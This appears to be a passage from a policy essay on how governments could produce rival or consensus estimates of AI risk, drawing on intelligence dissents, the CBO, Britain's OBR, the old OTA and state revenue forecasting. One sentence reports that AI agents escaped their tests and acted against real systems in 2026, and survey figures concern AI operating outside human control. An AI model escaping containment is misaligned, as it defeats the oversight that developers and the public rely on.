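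INR was also a permanent office, and it didn't dissent on every question. It accepted the majority view on chemical and biological weapons, which gave readers some reason to take its nuclear dissent seriously. They had much less reason to take Team B's disagreement seriously, because the organizers had picked its members for their views. Team B also disbanded after delivering its report, so it never had to revise its forecasts as evidence came in.

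Rivals need access to the same evidence and some control over how it is produced. During the tubes dispute, the CIA had a contractor spin sample tubes to see whether they could withstand centrifuge speeds, and it did not involve the Energy Department. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that, according to a CIA analyst, this was because the agency had funded the testing and wanted to prove certain things with it. But equal access isn't enough by itself, since Team B had the classified files and interpreted them less accurately than the analysts it was correcting.

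In all three cases the less alarming estimate was closer to the truth, but it would be dangerous to assume the same will hold for AI. In September 1962 the agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the CIA's own director, thought it would, and he was right. The cases better support the narrower claim that a standing office with real expertise can spot an error the majority has missed, though it is much less certain that anyone will act on what it finds.

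### Three judgements of AI risk in 2026

American officials and lawmakers produced three broad judgements of AI risk within six months, but these are rival estimates on only a few points.

The first was the intelligence agencies' joint report of March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such reports, prepared it with the other agencies. The director had dismissed the council's acting head in 2025. The report's short passage on AI called it a defining technology of the century and named China as the most capable competitor. It stressed that humans must keep control of the machines, but gave no probability that humans would fail to do so.

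The second was a survey of current and former officials and outside specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the results on 2 September in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Of the 111 respondents, 87% had served in the US government. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

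The third came from Congress, where the House intelligence committee released a review on 31 August of the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the review's 20 recommendations, listed in the committee's *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026), is on "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning rare events with extreme consequences. Gizmodo estimates that about a tenth of the review concerns AI, and most of that is about terrorists using it.

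| | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | House Intelligence Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which threats to the United States are most direct and serious? | What do national security practitioners expect from AI? | Did the reforms after 2001 work, and are the agencies ready for what comes next? |
| Period covered | Mainly the next year | Ten years for loss of control | The next 25 years |
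| Evidence gathered | Up to 14 March 2026 | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | About a year of briefings and hearings |
| Whose judgement | The agencies jointly | 111 individuals | A committee of both parties |
| Loss of human control | A concern, with no probability | Median of 33% | Not the main concern, which is misuse |

Much of the apparent disagreement over loss of control comes from the periods covered. If the risk were the same every year, a 33% chance over ten years would be about 4% in the first year. It would be lower still for someone who expects the danger to grow, and most respondents did not expect AI with roughly human-level general abilities until around 2032. An agency analyst could therefore share the survey's median view and leave it out of a report about the coming year. (A 4% chance of something so serious would arguably still deserve a number.)

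The survey's phrase also covers events of differing severity. Only one in four respondents put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more, so most must think that AI could operate outside human control without causing one. In July and August 2026, after the survey closed, several developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their tests and acted against real systems. Someone who counts such an escape as a loss of control will give a much higher figure than someone who counts only a permanent loss of control over AI in general.

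The 33% figure is also not an estimate by the US government. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and acknowledged that people already concerned about AI policy may be overrepresented. If everyone who did not complete the survey would have put the chance below 10%, the share at or above that level would fall from 87% to about 28%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*), so their backgrounds overlap and the 111 answers provide less information than 111 independent ones would.

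The difference over disinformation is clearer. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the agencies' assessment left it out. Survey respondents ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats, with 51% putting it in their top three. The House committee also complained that AI lets adversaries produce propaganda quickly and cheaply, in a passage that International Business Times quoted. A one-year horizon doesn't explain the omission, because the committee was describing something adversaries already do.

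Biological weapons are another case. The agencies' chapter on weapons of mass destruction discussed advances in biotechnology but not AI, although they noted elsewhere that AI could help design weapons. The House committee warned that developers find it very hard to stop their models from helping with such weapons while the models' abilities grow so fast, according to a CNBC report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026). In the survey, 70% of those who answered the question said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk. A commentator quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* was surprised to find more agreement there than among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Security officials may agree because they know things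 about attackers that biologists don't, or because they have read the same briefings.

None of the three bodies published its own tests of what AI models can do. Survey respondents largely agreed that the government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, and Cybersecurity Dive highlighted their view that the government cannot verify developers' claims. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) relied partly on the agencies it was reviewing. For example, its chapter on threats cited US intelligence for its description of China's military and cyber power. In the tubes dispute, by contrast, one department could put its own engineers' analysis against another's.

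Having many agencies doesn't ensure that any of them will study the right subjects. The House committee found that the intelligence agencies had suffered from an "understandable myopia on counterterrorism" for nearly 20 years while rival states gained ground. The agencies had separate staffs but the same customers, who kept asking about terrorism. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, suggested that the agencies may also have missed developments in AI. Senior officials said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models had surprised them, although private analysts had already written about the company. The article acknowledged that secrecy makes it hard to know what the agencies had noticed. It recommended that the National Intelligence Council publish a regular assessment of emerging technologies alongside the annual threat report.

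Such an assessment would be a natural place for rival estimates of AI. The March passage on AI is a single agreed text with no recorded dissent, so a reader can't tell whether the Energy Department or INR saw the risk differently. Joint assessments can show such disagreements, as the agencies' work on the origins of COVID-19 did. The council could ask each agency the same narrow question, such as how likely an AI agent is to cause a specified level of damage outside its developer's control within three years. It could then print the answers side by side and score them after three years. But unless at least two of the agencies had tested the models themselves, the answers would show differences in judgement more than in evidence.

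George's conditions would be difficult to meet. The NSA has far more money and influence than CAISSI, the civilian testing centre. The 30-day window is already tight for two sets of tests and leaves even less time to argue about the results. There is no obvious custodian either. The Super Intelligence Force could summon both offices, but its chair, the Director of National Intelligence, also oversees the NSA.

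## The case for a separate assessor working for the legislature

Rival executive agencies may disagree, but they all answer to the same president or prime minister, who has a large say in which findings lawmakers see. An executive that wants lawmakers to vote a certain way has little reason to give them an estimate that might persuade them otherwise. Supporters of a legislative assessor conclude that lawmakers need their own estimates.

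The Bush administration gave them a good example in 2003, when it asked Congress to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Some Republicans had refused to vote for anything that cost more than $400 billion over ten years. Medicare's chief actuary privately expected the bill to cost over $500 billion, and the head of the agency threatened to fire him if he answered lawmakers' questions. Congress passed the bill with an estimate of about $395 billion from its own budget office. Early the next year the White House put the cost at $534 billion. (The programme went on to cost less than either forecast, so the suppressed estimate was also the less accurate one.)

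Congress is worse placed on AI, because it has no estimate of its own and Executive Order 14409 doesn't require officials to send it even an unclassified summary of theirs. Companies are willing to fill the gap. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn described industry lobbyists offering lawmakers draft AI bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A lawmaker who wants to know which models would meet that test has to ask either the companies or the executive branch.

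### How the Congressional Budget Office works

Congress founded the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, after a long fight with President Nixon, who had refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Until then lawmakers had relied heavily on figures from the president's budget office, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). CBO still describes its work as an alternative to OMB's.

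The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the CBO's director for a four-year term, after hearing from the budget committees of both chambers. By law, they must choose the director without regard to party. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, but the U.S. president can't. The director hires the rest of the staff.

The CBO must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It starts from a baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue that assumes current laws generally stay in place. Analysts then estimate how the bill would change those figures, taking into account how people would respond to it. If a bill made a benefit more generous, for example, they would estimate how many more people would claim it. The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and its published estimate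 includes its reasoning and any costs that the bill would impose on states or private companies. It does not recommend how to vote. For tax measures, the CBO uses figures from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

A scorekeeper is an office whose estimate lawmakers or officials must use in a decision process. The CBO is the usual example. It calls its cost estimates "only advisory", but the rules of Congress give them force. Lawmakers set budget limits in advance, and a member can object to a bill that breaks them. Overriding such an objection in the Senate generally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so an unfavourable estimate can raise the number of votes a bill needs from 51 to 60.

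The stakes are highest in reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Byrd rule bars these bills from including unrelated provisions or provisions that would raise deficits after the years the bill covers. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the budget committees enforce these limits and can choose an estimate that the CBO would not have chosen.

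### One tax bill, two baselines

Senate Republicans made such a choice in June 2025. Many of the tax cuts Congress had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and the Republicans' main budget bill would make them permanent. Under the CBO's baseline, the cuts would end on schedule, so extending them would cost money. Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, under which the cuts would continue anyway. If a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, extending it for ten years costs $1 trillion on the first baseline and nothing on the second.

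In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), CBO director Phillip Swagel gave both results for the Finance Committee's part of the bill, which contained the tax cuts. He was answering questions from Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee.

| | CBO's baseline | Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the 2017 tax cuts without the bill | They mostly expire | They continue |
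| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Increase of nearly $3.5 trillion | Decrease of $0.3 trillion |
| Effect on deficits after 2034 | Increase | No increase |

The two results differ by about $3.8 trillion, which is the cost of extending the 2017 cuts according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Other parts of the bill cut spending, so the whole bill would add less than that to deficits on the CBO's baseline, nearly $3.3 trillion according to *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025). The Finance Committee's part would have broken both its own $1.5 trillion limit and the Byrd rule on that baseline, but it broke neither on the Senate's.

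On 29 June the Republican leader, John Thune, raised a point of order to establish that Lindsey Graham, the Budget Committee's chairman, could set the baseline (Washington Examiner, *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry ‘hypocrisy’*, 2025). A committee spokesperson said that section 312 of the 1974 budget law gave Graham that authority (Deseret News, 2025). The presiding senator announced that the chair "must rely on determinations made by the Budget Committee" (The Hill), and Democrats failed to overturn the ruling. They had wanted both parties to ask the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, but Republicans refused to meet. Graham maintained that the parliamentarian had already left the choice to him (The Hill, *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*). The bill became law on 4 July.

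Republicans had a reasonable argument about the baseline itself. Thune told the Senate that both parties had used current-policy baselines before, according to Roll Call (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's baseline doesn't follow current law strictly either, because Congress has ordered it to assume that many expiring spending programmes will continue, though not expiring income tax cuts. The CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) put the effect of the spending assumption and similar ones at $3.1 trillion over ten years, including $1.1 trillion for food aid.

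How the Senate made the change is harder to defend. Graham replaced the baseline for a bill that would otherwise have broken the rules, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, pointed out that the Finance Committee's part of the bill used both baselines at once. In a memo, the office of Sen. Alex Padilla, also a Democrat, called this use of section 312 unprecedented. Even the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee had warned in April that the Senate's plan set a dangerous precedent.

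The CBO published an estimate on each baseline before the vote. The Senate's majority could take away the force of the estimate it disliked, but it couldn't keep that estimate from the public. A legislative assessor of AI might have a similar experience, because an estimate of AI risk also needs a baseline. A new model may look dangerous compared with a world where attackers have no AI, yet add very little risk if they can already download one that is nearly as good. Legislators could choose the first baseline to support tighter controls or the second to support looser ones. Fixing the baseline in law beforehand would help, though a later majority could still change it.

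### Britain's independent forecaster

Britain responded to distrust of the executive's forecasts by taking the job away from ministers. Until 2010 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, had the final say over the official economic and budget forecasts. Critics suspected chancellors of favouring figures that let them meet their own budget rules. In 2010 the government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce the official forecasts instead, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2011. The OBR also checks the government's estimates of what new tax and spending measures will cost. The Chancellor appoints its head, but a committee of the House of Commons must consent.

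The OBR is independent, but it produces the British government's only official forecast. When it repeatedly overestimated productivity growth during the 2010s, the government's budget plans rested on the same mistake. Private forecasters could object, but no other part of government had a competing budget forecast. In Washington, by contrast, OMB and the CBO each publish projections that anyone can compare, and some US states make separate forecasters agree on one figure.

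The OBR's forecast still has a lot of influence. In September 2022, the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England stepped in to buy them, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement. The missing forecast was only one of the causes. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law requiring the OBR to assess any very large package of tax or spending measures, even if ministers don't ask.

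An AI version of the OBR might be UK AISI with its own statute and a head whom ministers could not appoint alone. That would make the British estimate harder for ministers to distort, without creating a second one. But the new body would lack the help that the OBR gets from investors, who can push up a government's borrowing costs within days if it ignores a budget forecast. No market does the same when a government ignores an estimate of AI risk.

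### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already had an office for judging technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and funded from 1974. In the 1960s, lawmakers voting on space, weapons and energy programmes got most of their technical advice from the agencies that ran those programmes. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces the OTA's history from these complaints.

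A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director for a term of up to six years. Committee chairs, the board or the director could request studies. Staff and outside contractors produced about 750 full assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from national security to health care. These documents set out options for Congress without recommending one. The OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in its last full year, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars.

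The even split didn't protect the office at first. Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's senior Republican had quit and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then withdrew from hiring and from choosing expert panels, and a new director, John Gibbons, kept the office out of party fights. In 1984 the OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

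Belonging to Congress may have helped the OTA stand up to the Pentagon, but it didn't protect the office from Congress itself. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to cut the cost of government, starting with some of Congress's own offices. Critics had long complained that the OTA's reports came too slowly to be used in legislation, that some were biased and that the office served only a narrow group of members. Their main argument in 1995 was that the OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the OTA's duties. Congress stopped funding the OTA that year but never repealed the 1972 law that created it.

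Goldman, whose organization campaigns for a revival, thinks the OTA closed because too few members used it. The CBO's survival supports this, since the same Republican majority that closed the OTA kept the CBO, which it needed to pass budgets. The CBO now produces more than 1,000 cost estimates a year, most of them required by procedure, while the OTA averaged roughly 35 documents a year, which members could ignore. Congress still saw some need for the OTA's kind of work. From 2002 it paid the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to assess technology, and in 2019 the GAO opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

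### The bill of October 2026

Four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, the Democrat leading the effort, warned in the announcement that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026).

The new office would report on important trends in science and technology and answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year, and would have to coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. These terms address the old complaints about speed and duplication. The Federation of American Scientists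 (2026) argues in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that neither existing agency does the same job, because the GAO mostly evaluates programmes already under way and the research service has to cover every subject before Congress.

The bill names no budget. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, less than a third of what the OTA received in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress, because its sponsors introduced it with about two months left on the calendar and similar bills have failed before. The 2019 version had 51 co-sponsors, all but one of them Democrats, and two later versions had 31 and 11, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026). Support from Obernolte, a Republican, is therefore a change, though a small one. If Congress does not pass the bill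 by early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress also has cheaper options in two draft bills from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, though neither would give it an AI tester. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make the GAO's technology office permanent. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science adviser who directs lawmakers' questions to existing offices and does extra research when none of them covers the subject.

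### Could it estimate AI?

An office given the OTA's legal powers could demand a good deal of information. Under the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a majority of the board can compel witnesses to attend and organizations to produce documents. If all 12 members voted, that majority would have to include at least one member from each party. A subpoena could probably obtain a developer's test records, incident reports and internal safety reviews. It is much less clear whether a power over "books, papers, and documents" would let the office run an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The Act also requires federal agencies to supply information on request, so the office could obtain test results held by the NSA and CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, though the executive would probably resist handing over classified ones.

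The office would have difficulty testing models itself. The 1972 Act forbids the OTA to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", and the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), the previous version of the revival bill, kept that ban. Lawyers could argue about whether a few analysts renting computers count as a test facility. The Act does let the office hire outsiders, so it could pay a university or a non-profit group to test a model if the developer agreed to share it. But $6 million would pay for only 15 evaluators at $400,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

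Such an office would therefore mostly review other people's tests. It could still be useful. Many estimates of AI risk differ because they make different assumptions about attackers and defences, and a reviewer can question those assumptions without a laboratory. But a reviewer can't easily discover that the testers gave up too soon and missed something the model could do. Congress could fix this by repealing the ban and paying for a laboratory, though that would create another place where dangerous tests might go wrong.

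The assessor's estimates would also need to be binding on some decision, and the Constitution limits which decisions those can be. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that let the head of the GAO determine spending cuts for the president to carry out, because Congress could not give executive power to an official whom it could remove. A 2010 law avoids this problem by having OMB, which is part of the executive branch, apply automatic cuts when new legislation raises the deficit. OMB generally uses its own estimates. Congress can require it to use the CBO's, but has rarely done so. A congressional office therefore probably couldn't decide on its own which AI models need a licence.

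Congress could instead let the office's estimate affect its own procedures. Its rules could require a risk estimate before a vote on any bill that changes controls on AI, and 60 Senate votes to pass a bill that the office expects to raise the risk above a set level. Alternatively, the office could estimate how many existing models a proposed threshold, such as the $1 billion and 50-person test in the industry's draft, would cover. That is closer to what the CBO does, and Congress would not have to agree first on how much risk is acceptable.

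### Scoring a risk that may never happen

Even a well-equipped office would face the objection that AI risk has no yearly outcome to compare with the office's estimates. The CBO learns each year what the deficit was, and publishes how its projections compared. But suppose one estimator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 99%. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second by odds of only 1.1 to 1, so an office could be badly wrong for decades without anyone being able to show it.

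The CBO has a milder form of this problem. Many of its individual cost estimates are hard to check because nobody can observe what the budget would have been without a given law. Readers judge the office partly on the parts of its estimates they can check, such as how many people signed up for a benefit.

An AI assessor could do the same by publishing forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. It might predict whether a model will complete a named cyber test by June, how many incidents developers will report involving agents that act outside their instructions, or how long hospitals will take to repair a known flaw. Suppose two estimators each forecast the same 20 events. One gives every event a 70% chance and the other gives every event a 40% chance. If 14 happen and the events are independent, the result favours the first estimator by odds of about 40 to 1. But one advance in AI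 may cause several of the events, which would weaken the evidence.

This reply is more convincing for estimates of capability than for estimates of harm. A good record of forecasting test scores and repair times shows that an office understands the technology and its defences, and checking forecasts against results may expose an estimator who is always too alarmed or too calm. A good record is weaker evidence that the office can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which may depend on events unlike any it has forecast. Legislators would therefore have more reason to rely on its estimate of how many models cross a threshold than on its estimate of how many deaths those models might cause.

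## The case for separate estimates and one agreed number

A legislature with its own forecasters can end up arguing with the executive about whose figure is right. In March 2013 the Illinois House voted 100 to 15 for a revenue forecast $549 million below the governor's, one day before he presented his budget, according to the Civic Federation's *Illinois Lacks an Executive-Legislative Consensus on Revenue Estimates* (2013). New Jersey avoids that deadlock by letting the governor decide. In 2012 and 2013 the governor's forecasts were well above those of the legislature's office, and when revenue fell short, the state filled the gap with one-off measures.

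The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Improving State Revenue Forecasting*, which describes the New Jersey case, found in 2014 that 28 states instead used consensus estimating, up from 23 in 1997. Under this method, the forecasters must agree on one number. The two branches can still disagree about taxes and spending, but they have to start from the same total. The government keeps its rival forecasters but acts on a single forecast.

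### How Kansas, Michigan and Florida agree

In Kansas, staff from the governor's budget office, the revenue department and the legislature's research department meet every spring and autumn with three economists from state universities. Each member brings a revenue estimate from their own model, according to CSG Midwest's *How states adopt revenue estimates* (2021). Duane Goossen, who attended for 12 years as state budget director, described members sharing their forecasts and then "a lot of discussion until consensus is reached" in KCUR's *The Kansas Consensus Revenue Meeting Has Educators Worried* (2015). The governor and the legislature both build their budgets on the agreed estimate.

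By law, only the budget director and the head of legislative research have to agree on the estimate. If they can't, *Joint estimates of revenue to state general fund* (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes) requires each branch to use its own director's figure, so Kansas would again have rival forecasts. The group meets in private, and the state's attorney general has advised that the open meetings law doesn't apply to it.

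Michigan does most of this in public. Its conference meets each January and May. The three voting members, called principals, are the state treasurer or budget director and the heads of the House and Senate fiscal agencies. Economists from the treasury and the two agencies present separate forecasts. Outside experts, often from universities, car companies and the Federal Reserve, then present theirs, and legislators can question any of them. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Conference procedures*, the principals must agree unanimously, normally within five days, and the chair must circulate papers comparing the alternatives. The January figure is the basis for the governor's budget proposal, and the May figure is the basis for the spending bills. The Civic Federation found that from 1992 to 2013 the principals failed to agree only once, at their first meeting.

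Florida uses the method for more than revenue. Some of its ten conferences forecast how many people will use state services. The principals are professional staff from the governor's office, the Senate and the House, and the head of the legislature's economic research office. All of them must agree on a forecast, and they can ask other participants to prepare alternatives. Under the Florida Senate's *Consensus estimating conferences; general provisions* (2020), once a conference convenes there is no official estimate until the principals reach a new consensus, so a principal who likes the old figure can't keep it in force by refusing to agree. The law also requires every other conference to use the official economic and population forecasts, which keeps the state's figures consistent but carries any mistake in those forecasts into all the others.

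### Indiana and the value of acceptance

Indiana adopted its system after a political breakdown. In 1975 Democrats controlled the state House, while Republicans held the Senate and the governor's office. Mikesell (2018), in *Often Wrong, Never Uncertain*, recalls that the process for producing a forecast failed, although the forecasts had not been especially inaccurate. By 1976 both parties had agreed to leave forecasting to a panel of economists and a bipartisan group of revenue specialists, according to a newspaper column by the economists Bohanon and Styring.

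The governor now appoints two members of Indiana's technical committee, and the two parties' caucuses in each chamber appoint the other four. The members agree on each model together, whereas their counterparts in Kansas bring rival models. They take their economic forecast from a private firm, S&P Global. Purdue Extension's *Capital Comments* (2022) explains that an outside firm isn't tempted to predict higher retail sales to raise the estimate of sales tax. But because all six members start from the same firm's view of the economy, the committee is better at reaching agreement than at catching a shared error.

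John Mikesell and his Indiana University colleague Justin Ross argued in *State Revenue Forecasts and Political Acceptance* (2014) that acceptance is the main gain. A revenue forecast is supposed to limit spending, but it can't do so if the people who want to spend more feel free to ignore it. Politicians whose own appointees helped produce the number find it harder to disown. They can then spend their time on what to fund. On this view a forecast has to be reasonably accurate, but it doesn't have to be better than every rival. (Whether consensus improves accuracy is a separate question, on which Franklin (2017), in *Revenue Forecasting Practices*, judged that the verdict was still out.)

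Mikesell helped prepare Indiana's forecasts for 40 years, so he is not a neutral source, but other states offer some support. In 2009 Connecticut's Republican governor and Democratic legislature took weeks to agree on a revenue figure. The state adopted a consensus process later that year, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reported in 2014 that such disputes had stopped. Indiana and Connecticut both adopted consensus estimating after a conflict, which suggests that it isn't adopted only by states whose politicians already get along.

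In Kansas, a harder case, revenue repeatedly fell short of the estimates after Governor Sam Brownback cut income taxes in 2012. *Kansas Revenue Estimating Group Meets Amid Controversy* (McLean, 2016) reported that Brownback blamed a weak economy and suggested that the estimating process was also at fault, even though his own officials took part in it. Goossen and Elizabeth McNichol, who had assessed all 50 states' procedures for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, blamed the tax cuts. Despite the governor's criticism of the process, both branches kept budgeting from the number it produced. In 2015 lawmakers reluctantly raised sales and cigarette taxes to balance the budget.

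Indiana lawmakers, too, have not always accepted the agreed forecast. They once found it too good to believe and worked from gloomier assumptions, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Lawmakers think ‘gloomy’ in spite of rosy forecast*. Assuming less than the forecast is less dangerous than assuming more, because the forecast still serves as a ceiling on spending.

### What agreement can hide

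A single number can make a forecast look more certain than it is. The Kansas Division of the Budget's *State General Fund Revenue Estimates for FY 2025 and FY 2026* (2025) shows how far off the state's agreed estimates have been. Kansas makes its first estimate more than six months before the fiscal year begins. From fiscal 1976 to 2024, the median error of those first estimates was 4.5%, and the error was above 10% in 11 of the 49 years. Revenue for fiscal 2022 was almost 36% above the first estimate, made during the pandemic. Indiana's forecast rose by $2.4 billion between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Purdue Extension's *Capital Comments* (2021).

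The forecasters usually know about the risks, but the agreed number may leave them out. In spring 2026 the Kansas group warned about the Iran war, oil prices and inflation, but assumed no significant downturn in its forecast. It expected the state and national economies both to grow by 2.0% a year. Kessler (2026), in *Consensus Revenue Estimating Group Projects Stable Economy while Acknowledging Risk Factors*, pointed out that the two growth rates matched in only one year between 2000 and 2025.

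Defenders can reply that a budget needs a total and that the group revises its estimate twice a year. But revisions help only if they come in time, and in 2025 and 2026 Kansas lawmakers finished their sessions before the spring estimate was ready. Printing a range beside the number would be a better remedy, and Kansas could easily calculate one from its past errors.

Critics also suspect that forecasters simply average their estimates, which would reward exaggeration. Suppose three forecasters expect revenue of $10 billion, $10.1 billion and $10.6 billion, and everyone knows that the group will take the average. The third can raise the average to $10.6 billion by claiming to expect $11.7 billion. Taking the middle figure would prevent this, since the result would stay at $10.1 billion, but it would also stay there if the third forecaster had good evidence for an even higher figure. Discussion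 partly solves both problems, because forecasters have to defend their models to people who know the same tax data.

Requiring agreement may still suppress a dissenting view that is right. If American intelligence agencies had had to agree on one answer about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, the classified estimate might have omitted the State Department's dissent, as the public version did. A unanimity rule protects dissenters only by giving them a veto, which someone who is wrong or has a political motive can use just as easily.

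In Louisiana, such a veto has twice kept an old forecast in force. The state's forecasting panel consists of the House speaker, the Senate president, the governor's representative and an independent economist, so politicians vote directly. Republican House leaders blocked a higher forecast for five months before the speaker gave way in April 2019, which freed $110 million for that year's budget and $119 million for the next, the Associated Press (2019) reported. In January 2020 the governor's representative held out for a bigger increase than the other three members would accept. The New Orleans radio station WWNO reported that this second deadlock left the governor to base his budget on a figure about $100 million below what economists expected.

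Using professional staff as principals, as Florida does, probably reduces this danger, although the staff still answer to politicians. Publishing each forecaster's original figure would also help. A forecaster who disagreed could then accept the agreed number for official use without pretending to believe it, and readers could later see whose figure was closest.

### An invented procedure for AI

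A government could adapt these rules to a narrow question about AI. For example, three bodies could estimate how many months remain until a particular cyber capability is widely available. Body A would be an intelligence agency, Body B a civilian testing centre, and Body C a legislative office that pays outside testers.

1. The bodies define the event. They settle on the first time that a model anyone can download breaks into a specified test network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts and for less than $1,000 an attempt. They also agree to assume that current laws and export controls stay in place.
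2. Each body does its own tests and gives a neutral clerk a sealed estimate, with a range and its reasons. All three are due on the same day, so nobody can adjust a figure to fit the others.
3. The clerk opens the estimates, and the bodies have two weeks to explain the gaps between them.
4. They agree on one figure and publish it with a range, the sealed originals, any revisions and the reasons for whatever disagreement is left. If they can't agree, they publish the three estimates without a joint figure.
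5. They repeat the exercise every three months and score the old estimates once the event happens.

| | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed estimate | 8 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Range (80% likely to contain the answer) | 4–15 months | 6–24 months | 12–60 months |
| Attempts allowed per task in its tests | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Will developers keep releasing their best open models? | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
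| Estimate after discussion | 9 months | 12 months | 20 months |

The discussion shows that Body C gave the models too few attempts, so it repeats its tests and cuts its estimate by ten months. It still doubts that developers will keep releasing their strongest models for anyone to download, and more testing can't settle that. The three bodies agree on 12 months, with a range of 5 to 40, and Body C's reason for expecting longer appears beside the figure.

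A law could then require the executive and the legislature to use the 12-month figure when they set deadlines and budgets for protecting hospitals and utilities, while leaving them free to decide how much protection to buy. They would also need to read the ranges, because the single figure doesn't show the chance of an earlier arrival. If hospitals need six months to repair their systems, Body B's original range implies a 10% chance that the capability arrives within that time, and Body A's implies a higher chance.

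### Where the comparison with revenue fails

State forecasters know what they are forecasting, because tax receipts are a sum that officials will eventually count, and Michigan and Florida tell forecasters to assume that current law continues. AI capability has no such agreed quantity. "Widely available" could mean that anyone can download a model, that a company sells access to it cheaply, or that criminals have stolen a copy. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 90% might change the answer by more than the difference between forecasters' estimates. A model could also pass the test because its developer had trained it on similar networks, and then fail against real ones.

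The three AI bodies would also get feedback more slowly than Kansas does. Kansas can check receipts against its estimates every month and has 50 years of results to learn from. The AI bodies might wait a year or more for a single result, and by then they would probably need a harder test. The forecast could also change the outcome. If a 12-month warning persuaded developers to hold back their models, the event might come late and make a good forecast look wrong. Kansas deals with a simpler form of this problem by adjusting its old estimates for the expected effect of new tax laws. Nobody has an equally good way to calculate how many months a warning about AI has delayed an event.

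States also have a strong reason to agree on a revenue forecast, because they can't write a credible budget without one. But a government can keep making AI policy without an agreed estimate, so officials who dislike where the discussion is heading can let it fail. A legislature would have to create the pressure to agree, perhaps by withholding money for a programme until the bodies report.

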